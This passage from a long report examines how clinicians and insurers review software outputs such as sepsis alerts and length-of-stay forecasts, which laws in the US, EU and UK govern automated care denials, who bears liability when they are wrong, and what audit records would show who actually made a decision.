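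A flag that is right one time in five can still be useful, since sepsis kills quickly and checking a patient again takes little time. But it is a poor basis for automatic treatment, and the time spent on checks adds up. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy requires staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. His figure is an estimate and concerns a different system. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

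### Nurses who expect to take the blame

In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held online focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals. The nurses discussed five invented scenarios, including one where an AI gives persuasive but misleading advice. They said they would check any recommendation against the monitor and the patient, and would want the power to delay or reject it.

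They also expected to answer for the result. One said that if a nurse followed AI advice without questioning it and the patient came to harm, "the fault is ours". Another pointed out that nurses already question doctors' orders, so they could hardly obey software without question. This standard is fair when a nurse has the time and authority to check, but it would be too harsh on a nurse in Hart's position who had raised the objection and then given way.

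The answers show what these nurses believe they ought to do. Of the 38 nurses, 35 had never or rarely used AI for problems in intensive care, so few could describe what they had done when an alert was wrong. Sengul and colleagues acknowledge that real decisions may differ from those the nurses anticipated. In the automation-bias trials, even physicians trained in AI became less accurate when its advice was wrong.

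Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, used a chest sensor that her unit was trying out. It sent alerts about changes in vital signs. She told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and often led to nothing, and that managers seemed to regard nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the sensor after about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. That outcome supported the nurses' complaint, at least about the sensor's usefulness.

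At a New York City Council hearing, members of the New York State Nurses Association argued that hospitals were spending on AI while wards remained short of staff. One of them, Denash Forbes, testified that nurses must still check the work of Sofiya, an AI agent that telephones heart patients at Mount Sinai hospital before a procedure. The director of the unit that uses Sofiya credits it with saving more than 200 nursing hours in five months. The net saving depends on whether that figure already accounts for the time nurses spend checking. Union testimony is good evidence of what members object to, but not of how many nurses face the same problem.

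### What physicians fear about denials

Surveys can reach many more people. *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials* (Lubell, 2025) reports an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of 1,000 practising physicians, 400 of them in primary care, in which 61% said they feared that insurers' use of unregulated AI was increasing denials. The AMA's own article makes stronger claims. Its headline presents the increase as a fact, and according to its subheading, over 60% of doctors say that AI tools systematically deny necessary care.

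Physicians who fear that software is increasing denials have no way to measure the increase, because they see the denial but usually not whether software played a part. Only insurers have the records that could show its effect. The AMA also campaigns for limits on prior authorization, which is a reason to read its summary carefully but not to doubt that the physicians answered sincerely.

Physicians are better placed to report what happened to their own patients. In the same survey, 29% said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for someone in their care. That figure is a share of physicians, not patients, and covers prior authorization with or without AI. It also depends on each physician's judgement that the delay or denial caused the harm.

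Only 20% of the physicians surveyed said they always appeal a denial, and 67% gave doubts about success, based on past experience, as a reason for not appealing. Yet according to records, Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most appealed denials. The comparison is inexact because the survey also covered physicians who deal with other kinds of insurer. The physicians may be too pessimistic, or they may appeal only their strongest cases and judge the others correctly. If many are too pessimistic, some wrong denials stand because a physician expected to lose, and the insurer never has to explain them.

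## What the law says about who decides and who is liable

American insurers must follow some rules when they use software to deny care, although the physicians in the AMA's survey feared "unregulated" AI. Federal rules have applied to Medicare Advantage insurers since January 2024, and more than a dozen states have passed their own laws. Nearly all of these rules require a qualified person to make or review each medical denial. They differ in how much of the work that person must do, and under some of them the signature on the rehabilitation patient's file would be enough.

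### Medicare's rule on predictions

In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sent insurers a memo with an example very close to the rehabilitation case. According to the memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending care. The insurer can end coverage only if the patient no longer needs that level of care, and it must reassess her to establish this before sending the notice.

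The insurer in the example could argue that it complied. The coordinator gathered current information on day 14, a physician reviewed it, and the notice went out on day 15. The forecast determined the timing of the review but was not the only basis for the decision. The physician also met the requirements listed in FindLaw's *Organization determinations*, which are an unrestricted licence from any US state or territory and sufficient expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. The rule sets no minimum time for a review.

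The physician's signature passes as proof that a qualified person reviewed the case. But the insurer's decision also has to rest on the patient's own record, and it probably breaks that rule because the physician never saw the therapist's note about the stairs.

CMS also forbids insurers from using software to apply coverage criteria they have not published. If coordinators treat day 17 as a limit, they are in effect using the forecast as an unpublished criterion.

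The patient's best protection is to appeal. If she does, the insurer must prove that ending coverage was correct and explain in detail why she no longer qualifies. A forecast doesn't meet either requirement. She doesn't have to show that a model influenced anyone. But if she gets the notice on day 15 and coverage ends on day 17, she normally has only until noon on day 16 to request a fast appeal.

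If she doesn't appeal, little else in the rules would expose the problem. Mello and colleagues point out that the federal standards do not require insurers to have a process for ensuring compliance. Proposed rules on bias in insurers' AI never took effect. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a trade publication's summary, reports that CMS left further safeguards to future rulemaking.

### California and the states that followed

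State insurance laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, so the rehabilitation patient would need an ordinary commercial policy to benefit from them. The table compares seven of these laws. The entries for the four passed in 2026 come from National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

| State | What the reviewer must do before a medical denial | What software may not do | In force |
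|---|---|---|---|
| California | Consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | Deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | January 2025 |
| Texas | No new duty | Make a denial "wholly or partly" | September 2025 |
| Washington | Consider the same three things as in California | Be the sole basis for a denial | June 2026 |
| Arizona | Review each case individually, using independent medical judgment | Not mentioned | After 30 June 2026 |
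| Iowa | Make the final decision | Be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading care | July 2026 |
| Georgia | Take part in the review as a clinical peer | Supersede the peer's judgment | January 2027 |
| Utah | Use independent medical judgment | Be the only source the reviewer relies on | January 2027 |

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it still applies to an insurer that uses a simple formula. The tool may not "supplant" a provider's decision-making or base its result solely on data about groups. A one-page summary that omits a therapist's note is a poor way to consider someone's individual circumstances, so signing off on one would probably not satisfy the law.

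An older part of the same statute might have helped the patient more. When an insurer reviews care that is under way, the care cannot stop until the insurer has told the treating provider and the provider has agreed to a suitable care plan. Someone who knew about the stairs would have had a say before she went home. A denial letter to a provider must also give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the provider at least knows whom to question.

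An early version of the Texas law, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* (2025), would have barred using software to "suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a denial. The version that passed kept only "make". It also allows software for administrative support, which seems to include scheduling a file for review on day 14. A court could still decide that a forecast "partly" made the denial, but lawmakers seem to have chosen to permit recommendations, since they deleted the other verbs. The signature would therefore probably satisfy Texas law.

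The physician's signature in the example would be hardest to defend in Arizona, where the law does not mention AI. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), the insurer's medical director may not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The physician relied solely on a coordinator's page, and it makes no difference whether that page was based on a model, a printed table or a colleague's judgment. According to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives, an earlier draft would also have made it unprofessional conduct to deny a claim without reviewing it individually, but the final law left that out.

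Iowa and Washington bar insurers from relying solely on AI, but an insurer can satisfy that rule if the reviewer looks at anything besides the AI's output, even when the output decides nearly every case. Washington's list of what the reviewer must consider therefore matters more than its ban.

### The federal push against state AI laws

Congress could override some of these state laws. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and a later White House framework that asks Congress to override "cumbersome" ones. The framework would let states keep enforcing general fraud and consumer protection laws, so it is unclear whether laws about insurance denials would be overridden.

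An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, although the threat of a lawsuit may discourage a legislature, according to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*. In June 2026, two House members from different parties proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. But the draft covers laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The laws in the table concern how insurers use software, so the bill would probably not override most of them.

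The dispute was still going on in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had opposed every such federal attempt since the executive order.

### SCHUFA, and when a score counts as the decision

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took a similar approach at first. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company could therefore argue that Article 22 did not apply because a person had made the final decision.

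In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made that argument much harder to make. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and said that it merely supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

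The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The rehabilitation patient faces the same gap, because the physician cannot explain the 17 days and the model's developer can say that a physician decided.

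This makes SCHUFA the closest legal match to the idea of a hidden override. The test under most of the American laws is whether a qualified person took part, while the European test is how much that person's decision depended on the score, so a human name on the record is not conclusive.

The match isn't perfect. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. That is an agreement rate, so it would not distinguish the hypothetical insurers A and B, although only B's physicians drew strongly on the model. The Court of Justice did not say how strong the reliance must be or how to measure it.

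SCHUFA also concerned two separate companies. In the rehabilitation case, the forecast, the coordinator and the physician may all belong to one insurer, so it is less certain that the same reasoning applies. European data protection authorities had already issued guidelines that cover this situation. The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The physician had the authority and competence but saw only the data the coordinator had selected.

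If the patient lived in Germany, her insurer could not safely rely on the signature. Her case would be strong if records showed that coverage nearly always ended on the predicted day, but weaker if coordinators often extended stays and the forecast only prompted them to review a case.

Winning that argument would not automatically get her another week of therapy. Article 22 permits automated decisions in some circumstances, such as when a national law authorises them with safeguards. Decisions based on health data also need either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Where an exception applies, the person can usually still give her own account, contest the result and demand that a human intervene, which for this patient would mean having someone read the note about the stairs.

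### Oversight in the EU's AI Act and in British law

The EU's AI Act regulates the conditions in which people review software's outputs. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These are close to the conditions that make a reviewer's signature meaningful, though the Act does not explicitly protect reviewers who often disagree with the system.

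These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays may therefore have to wait until 2028 for the Act's full protection.

Some tools in this field will not qualify as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who gets public benefits and healthcare services, and systems that triage emergency patients. A tool used by a Medicare-style insurer spending public money would probably be covered. A private health insurer's tool might not be, because the entry for health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing, not decisions to end care. The Act also excludes simple software that only follows rules written by people. A formula like Australia's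 for home care might be excluded for that reason, although Article 22 would still apply to it.

Under the AI Act, the test would be whether the insurer had given the physician a fair chance to disagree, not whether the physician's signature was genuine. The physician was given thirty files in an afternoon, a one-page summary and no information about the model's error rate, which suggests that the insurer had not. Any breach would be the insurer's, which is a fairer result than blaming the physician.

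Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to predict things about someone). Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

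The British test would be hard to apply to the rehabilitation case. The physician had eight minutes, medical knowledge and the power to refuse, which is more than a token role. But the involvement may not have been meaningful if the physician could have learned about the stairs only by opening a file that the schedule left no time to read. The signature would probably fail the test if the insurer's records showed that this was normal, and might pass if the physician regularly opened files and sometimes extended coverage. SCHUFA does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

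The new law loosened the rules for many automated decisions but kept the tighter limits on those that use health data. Care decisions nearly always use health data, so it still matters whether a person is meaningfully involved.

### The treating clinician's liability

A court that decides the reviewer did not truly make the decision may still hold someone else liable for the harm. American courts have often looked first at the treating clinician.

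In January 1977, surgeons in California operated on Lois Wickline for a blocked artery. She had complications, and her surgeon asked Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance programme, to pay for eight more days in hospital. A nurse who reviewed the request would not approve all eight and telephoned a physician consultant, who authorised four without examining the patient. Her doctors sent her home after those four days without asking for more. Her condition worsened, and surgeons later had to amputate her leg.

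In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), a California appeal court reversed a jury verdict that had found the state liable. The court held that a physician who complies without protest with an insurer's limit, against their own medical judgment, cannot pass ultimate responsibility to the insurer. On that reasoning, the doctor at the rehabilitation unit would have to object to the end of coverage and help the patient appeal.

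The court left some room for insurers to be held liable if harm resulted from defects in how they designed or ran their cost controls, such as arbitrarily ignoring doctors' appeals. A 1% target applied to individual coordinators might be such a defect, though no court has decided this.

A later California case, *Wilson v. Blue Cross of Southern California* (1990), shifted some of the responsibility to the insurer. The insurer had refused to pay for more than about ten days of psychiatric hospital care, although the patient's doctor wanted three to four weeks. The patient left hospital and killed himself. The appeal court held that the insurer could be liable if its refusal was a substantial factor in his death, even if others had contributed. The doctor's failure to appeal the refusal did not automatically clear the insurer.

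Both cases predate predictive models, but the rule in *Wilson* fits them well because more than one person or organisation can be a substantial factor. A court could apply it to a forecast without ruling on whether the model or the physician made the decision. The patient would still have to prove that ending coverage early harmed her, for example by showing that another week of therapy would probably have prevented a fall on the stairs.

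The reviewing physician is harder to sue, because many courts find a duty of care only where there is a doctor–patient relationship, and a reviewer has usually never met the patient. A medical board may be able to act instead. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an insurer's medical director in Arizona had refused to authorise gallbladder surgery that a surgeon considered necessary. An appeal court held that this was a medical decision and that the state's medical board could examine it. The board may already have some of the power that Arizona's lawmakers left out of their 2025 law.

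### The insurer's liability under ERISA

Most Americans under 65 get health insurance through an employer. A federal law from 1974, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), governs most of these plans and sharply limits what patients can recover in court.

In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the US Supreme Court considered the cases of two such patients together. One of them, Ruby Calad, had surgery, and her physician recommended a longer hospital stay. A nurse working for her insurer, Cigna, decided she did not meet the plan's criteria. Calad went home, developed complications and had to return to the hospital. She sued under a Texas law that required insurers to use ordinary care in coverage decisions. The Court ruled unanimously that ERISA blocked her claim.

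ERISA lets a patient sue for the benefit her plan refused. Suppose an employer plan refuses to cover seven days of rehabilitation at $500 a day, and the patient goes home and has a fall that costs her $60,000. She might recover up to $3,500 for the seven days, and perhaps her legal fees, but not the $60,000. An insurer that ends coverage too early therefore risks little more than the cost of the care it should have covered.

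ERISA also limits the reach of state laws on AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to rein in health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* reports that state laws do not apply to the 156 million people with employer coverage. That figure overstates the gap, because states can still regulate insurance that an employer buys from an insurer. The main exemption is for plans in which the employer pays claims itself, but KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage are in these plans.

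The federal government can enforce ERISA too. KFF describes a case in which the Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk without judging medical necessity for each one. The company settled and set up a fund for the patients. Most patients won't get this close to a legal finding about automated denial on their own, but a settlement leaves the law unclear. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, and nobody has yet issued guidance on what that means when software does part of the review.

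*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) reviews a 2026 paper in which Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, proposes a way around ERISA. ERISA overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, but it has never blocked general product safety rules. Oliva would therefore have states regulate coverage software as a product, much as the FDA regulates high-risk medical devices. A specialised state office would test each algorithm before use and monitor it afterwards, and patients could sue over violations. The duties would fall on the vendor, so the same software would meet the same standard whichever kind of plan used it.

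Oliva concedes that courts might still apply ERISA to such a law, but argues that the law would then cover everyone except people in self-insured employer plans. That seems optimistic for Medicare Advantage, since federal law also overrides most state regulation of those plans.

The proposal would work best against software that performs poorly. It would do less about hidden overrides, because an insurer could still turn a length-of-stay model's forecast into an end date even if the model passed every accuracy test. The state office would have to test how customers use the software as well as how accurately it predicts. It would also need to deal with insurers that own their vendors, as UnitedHealth owns naviHealth.

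### Hospitals and developers

A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, and since the 1960s American courts have also held hospitals liable for their own failings. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost his leg after a doctor put on a plaster cast that was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the jury could find the hospital itself negligent, partly because it had too few trained nurses to notice the danger and report it.

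That principle would apply to the protocol that Adam Hart refused to follow. If following it had harmed the patient, her lawyers could have sued over the protocol itself, without showing that the nurse who followed it was careless. A hospital that ignored nurses' complaints about the alerts would be in a worse legal position than one that investigated them.

Federal anti-discrimination law adds a duty for hospitals and many insurers. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), organisations that receive federal health funds must continually check for and reduce the risk that their decision tools discriminate by race, sex, age, disability or certain other characteristics. The rule also covers tools that are not automated, so it would apply to a printed table of average stays. But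 it would not help a patient whose care ended too early for reasons unrelated to these characteristics.

Developers are the hardest to hold liable. American courts disagree about whether software is a product under product liability law, and a developer can often blame the way its customer used the software. The White House framework would stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, while Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports an October 2026 draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers.

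The EU is making such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. This would address much of the problem that Lawton and colleagues describe in England, where the directive does not apply. But the claim would still depend on the product being defective. If a forecast is right for most patients and its instructions warn against using it to end care, the insurer is probably at fault.

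### Open delegation in Utah

Utah, by contrast, has tried openly letting software make some medical decisions. The state can suspend particular rules for companies testing new technology. In 2026, it allowed one company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. In October, it allowed an AI from another company, Nolla Health, to issue new prescriptions for acne.

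"Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes how human review of the acne system will shrink. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards, and from then on a physician reviews only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

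After the first stage, the software's decisions no longer carry a physician's name, so there is no hidden override. A patient who develops a bad rash knows that the software chose the cream and that the company offered the service with the state's permission. A hidden override is more likely in the first stage, because a physician who expects the AI to be right may approve all 100 prescriptions without much thought.

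The numbers also limit what the early checks can show. If the AI made a serious mistake in 1% of cases, 500 reviews would almost certainly include at least one. If it made such a mistake once in 1,000 cases, there is about a 61% chance that they would include none:

0.999^500 = 0.61

That may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm. It would be much less reassuring for insulin.

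From January 2027, the same state will require an insurer's reviewer to use independent medical judgment before refusing care. The two policies are compatible because a patient turned away by the software can still see a doctor, while a patient refused by an insurer may have no affordable alternative. Manatt's *The Six AI Policy Issues From Q1 That Matter Most* predicts that several other states will create similar programmes for testing new technology. If those states extend the programmes to riskier decisions, they will need to settle in advance who pays when the software is wrong.

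### What regulators can inspect

Regulators can often get more information about an insurer's automated systems than patients can. The Texas insurance commissioner may inspect an insurer's use of these systems at any time, and California requires insurers to keep their tools open to inspection. By April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a 2023 template from the national association of insurance regulators. KFF reports that under this template, regulators can ask how an insurer or its vendor developed, tested and used a system, and about its results. UnitedHealth's patients could not obtain the source code of nH Predict in court, but a regulator with these powers might be able to obtain similar material for the plans it oversees.

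An inspector could not detect a hidden override from source code alone and would also need performance targets and time logs. The laws in the table do not require insurers to measure how much a model influences decisions.

Washington State will require insurers to report the percentage of prior authorization denials that AI "aided". If insurers A and B both used an AI model for every denial, both would report 100%, even if the model swayed far more decisions at B. An insurer might also leave out cases where it used a forecast only to set the review date. The figure will be a useful measure of how common these tools are, but it won't show who made the decisions.

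RISE reports that a 2026 Maryland law requires insurers to report their denials every quarter and allows the commissioner to investigate a significant increase. This would be a good way to notice a rise like the one in UnitedHealth's denials of post-acute care, but those denials were in Medicare Advantage plans, to which state insurance laws generally do not apply.

A state can avoid some of these limits when it is the customer. *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reports that Connecticut announced AI rules for its own employees' health plans in September 2026. ERISA does not cover government employee plans, and an insurer that breaks the rules may risk losing a large contract.

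Penalties are otherwise a weak point. California can fine an insurer for each failure, and the law firm Reed Smith warns that violations may also bring criminal penalties. But InsuranceNewsNet notes that large insurers can easily afford state fines. Someone also has to discover the failure first, and regulators have little reason to look at a signed denial that nobody appeals. WISeR, the federal government's trial of outside reviewers in Medicare, has also been difficult to examine. KFF reports that attempts to get information about its AI tools have ended up in court.

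## Documentation that shows who decided

The only document a regulator finds about the decision to end the rehabilitation patient's coverage might be the physician's attestation, a signed statement that he or she examined the case and made the decision. The physician could honestly sign it after spending four minutes on a summary or an hour on the whole file, regardless of whether the model had predicted 17 days or 24.

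An attestation still gives a patient or a medical board someone to question, and a reviewer who signs a false one risks discipline. In one system that El Arab and colleagues reviewed, a nurse had to attest to every automated call to patients before a procedure, so the nurse at least had a chance to catch an error.

More specific wording would make an attestation harder to sign without reviewing the case. If the form had asked the physician to confirm reading the therapist's notes from the past week, the physician would have had to open the file to sign it truthfully.

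### What the record should contain

Hospital software already logs who opened which part of a patient's record and when. But these logs do not capture the use of AI models, according to *A global log for medical AI* by Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025). They propose a standard called MedLog, in which software creates an entry each time a model runs. The entry identifies the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs and the output, and staff or software can add the outcome and any feedback later. The version matters because a model's performance can change between releases, as *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) points out about language models.

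Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. Clinicians in an intensive care unit in Bern had complained that a warning system sounded too often just after patients arrived. The logs for 212 patients showed that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, and the hospital stopped sending those alarms to physicians. The logs also revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside could have seen, in which the predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results got older, even for patients who were about to deteriorate.

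MedLog is well suited to finding faults in a model. A record that shows who decided also needs the target or default in force, the reviewer's authority and what the patient was told, but MedLog has no fields for these. The table gives a fuller record for the rehabilitation patient, with an invented version number and reading time.

| What the record should contain | Entry for the rehabilitation patient |
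|---|---|
| Output and model version | Predicted stay of 17 days, version 3.1 |
| Who saw the output, and when | Coordinator, on day 1; not shown to the physician |
| Target or default in force | Coverage ends on the predicted day unless someone extends it; review opens three days before |
| Evidence the reviewer opened | One-page summary, 4 minutes; patient's file not opened |
| Time available | 30 files in four hours |
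| Reviewer's name and authority | Physician's name, specialty and licence; may end or extend coverage, or send the file back |
| Reasons | Wound has healed; walks forty metres with a frame |
| What the patient was told | End date and appeal rights, on day 15; nothing about the prediction |

The attestation makes it look as if a physician chose the end date on day 14. According to the fuller record, the date had been in the insurer's system since day 1, before anyone could know how well she would recover. The physician never opened the file with the therapist's note about the stairs.

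A hidden override is normally hard to establish from a single case, but here the entry for the default shows that a longer prediction would have kept her covered past day 17, whatever the physician thought of the summary. The record does not show what the physician would have done after reading the therapist's note, or whether ending coverage at day 17 was medically wrong.

Reading times can mislead. A file left open during a phone call looks like careful reading, while an experienced physician may find the important note in a minute. If managers set a minimum time, some reviewers will leave files open to meet it. The times are most useful at the extremes, such as when a physician has signed thirty denials without opening any of the files.

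*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that clinicians should tell patients what the system contributed, whether it changed the proposal, which of its limits matter in their case and how a professional checked it. Clinicians would have to do this when an output is a reason for choosing or excluding an option, or determines the urgency of care or the timing of follow-up. The framework covers conversations between patients and clinicians, and nobody has yet tested it in practice, but an insurer could apply the same idea to its notices. The patient's notice could have said that a computer prediction had set the date of her review and that a physician had then read a one-page summary. That would have given her good reason to ask whether the physician knew about the stairs.

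### Reasons for departing, but none for agreeing

Many organisations ask reviewers to explain a decision only when it departs from the automated output. Australia's home-care department, for example, requires assessors to give a reason whenever they use the override function, and monitors its use.

Departing from the model's recommendation takes longer than agreeing with it when the physician must write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. Suppose agreeing takes five seconds and departing takes an extra four minutes. A physician who wants to depart in 5 of 30 files needs 20 more minutes, which is more than the schedule allows for two files.

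Requiring reasons only for departures from the model also leaves the organisation with no reasons for the decisions in which a hidden override could occur. Under this rule, the hypothetical insurers A and B would each have 20 explanations and 980 signatures with no explanation. None of the roughly 380 decisions that the model swayed at insurer B would have a recorded reason.

Reviewers who depart from an automated recommendation can treat similar patients differently, so it is fair to ask them for a written reason that a supervisor can check. Reviewers who agree with the recommendation should not be exempt, since someone who agrees without reading the file can also treat a patient unfairly.

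Di Palma and colleagues propose that clinicians record why they accepted, modified or rejected a recommendation. At a minute per file, explaining all 980 agreements would take each insurer more than 16 hours of physicians' time. Software could instead prompt physicians for a reason for a random tenth of these agreements, which would take under two hours.

Reviewers may respond with stock phrases such as "agree with assessment". It would be better to ask them which fact about the patient most strongly supported the decision and where in the file they found it. A blind first reading goes further, since the reviewer has to commit to a decision before seeing the model's output.

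### What override records have shown so far

There seems to be very little research on whether the reasons reviewers record are any good. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies, one of which used structured records of overrides. In that study, by Mattay and colleagues, software helped emergency physicians enter the reason for a scan in a standard form so that it could score whether the scan was appropriate. A low score triggered an alert. The share of orders the software could not score fell from 81% to 45%, but physicians changed only 0.1% of all imaging orders because of an alert.

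That figure includes orders that never triggered an alert. If, for example, 2% of orders had triggered one, physicians would have changed 5% of those and gone ahead with the rest. The rate of changed orders doesn't show whether the reasons they recorded for going ahead were sound or just the quickest options to pick on the form. The alerts added an average of 24 seconds, which is enough time to record a simple fact but not to reconsider a difficult case.

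A hospital could check the reasons staff give for overrides by giving a sample of the records to clinicians who do not know how the patients fared, and having them compare each reason with the chart. This works only if the reasons are specific. A reviewer could confirm that a patient had a dialysis catheter, which was Adam Hart's reason for refusing to give fluids, but could not check a record that lists only "clinical judgement" as the reason.

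Specific reasons can also show what staff misunderstand about a tool and what is wrong with the tool itself. If the caseworker in Douglas County who thought the score used criminal records had written that down, a trainer could have corrected the mistake. In Allegheny County, a fault made some families' histories appear empty. A few notes from staff that the score didn't match the family's records might have led someone to find the fault sooner.

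### Records as evidence against clinicians

Clinicians have reason to worry that lawyers will use these records against them. Saleem and colleagues explain that in the United States, a manufacturer may meet its duty to the patient by adequately informing the treating physician, which leaves the physician more exposed to liability. A record that a physician dismissed a warning with a two-word explanation will help the patient's lawyer, and the jury experiments suggest that jurors would be receptive to the lawyer's case.

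Physicians who expect their override reasons to be used against them may agree with outputs they doubt, or write reasons meant to protect them in court. A hospital could promise not to use override reasons in disciplinary cases, but it could not promise that a court would never demand them.

The same record can also protect a clinician. A specific reason written at the time is better evidence than a memory three years later, and the rehabilitation physician could point to the thirty files and the missing note. But the record protects clinicians only if it also includes the organisation's decisions, because a log of alerts and clicks gives a court evidence about the nurse or physician but not about the manager who set the target.

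Saleem and colleagues therefore want each hospital to name an accountable owner for every system and monitor how well it works on the hospital's own patients. In one study they reviewed, a system for COVID-19 admissions became worse at ranking patients by risk after the hospitals began using it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, its scores for two outcomes fell from 0.91 to 0.85 and from 0.89 to 0.80. A physician who sees a few patients a day could not detect that decline. Only 3 of the 20 studies with technical information reported any provision for updating or maintaining the model.

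### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them will have to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties follow the same postponed timetable as the Act's oversight rules. Only the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces from a camera, must identify the people who checked a result. A hospital's triage system could therefore probably comply without recording who reviewed its output.

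Six months is also a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute about care. The lawsuit over Gene Lokken's care, for example, began at least ten months after his injury. An insurer that deleted its logs after six months would have had none to produce, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

American rules have focused on what software companies disclose about a model, not on how staff use it. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers had to describe in plain language uses outside the tool's intended scope.

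This requirement will end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, removed it in a rule published in October, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). The rule aims to reduce the burden on developers. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and eventually dropped 14, but it removed the disclosures about AI as proposed.

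Nonalgorithmic reports the agency's argument that clinicians rarely opened these descriptions while treating patients, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Most public commenters opposed this change. Some replied that the real readers were the hospital committees that buy and monitor software. They have the better argument, because a committee needs to know a tool's limits before turning its output into a protocol. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review. A hospital that still wants the information will have to require it by contract.

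The disclosures would probably not have helped the rehabilitation patient, because the rule covers certified health record software, not an insurer's own tools. A description of a model also could not show who made a particular decision. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals also log overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review takes.

Figures from WISeR, Medicare's trial of outside reviewers, show why it is useful to record both the first result and the final one. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, according to a *Washington Post* analysis cited by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). Reviewers approved 58% of the requests that had not passed at first (22 of every 38), which is strong evidence that they were not just signing what the software produced. The figures don't show how much the software influenced the refusal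 of the remaining 16%.

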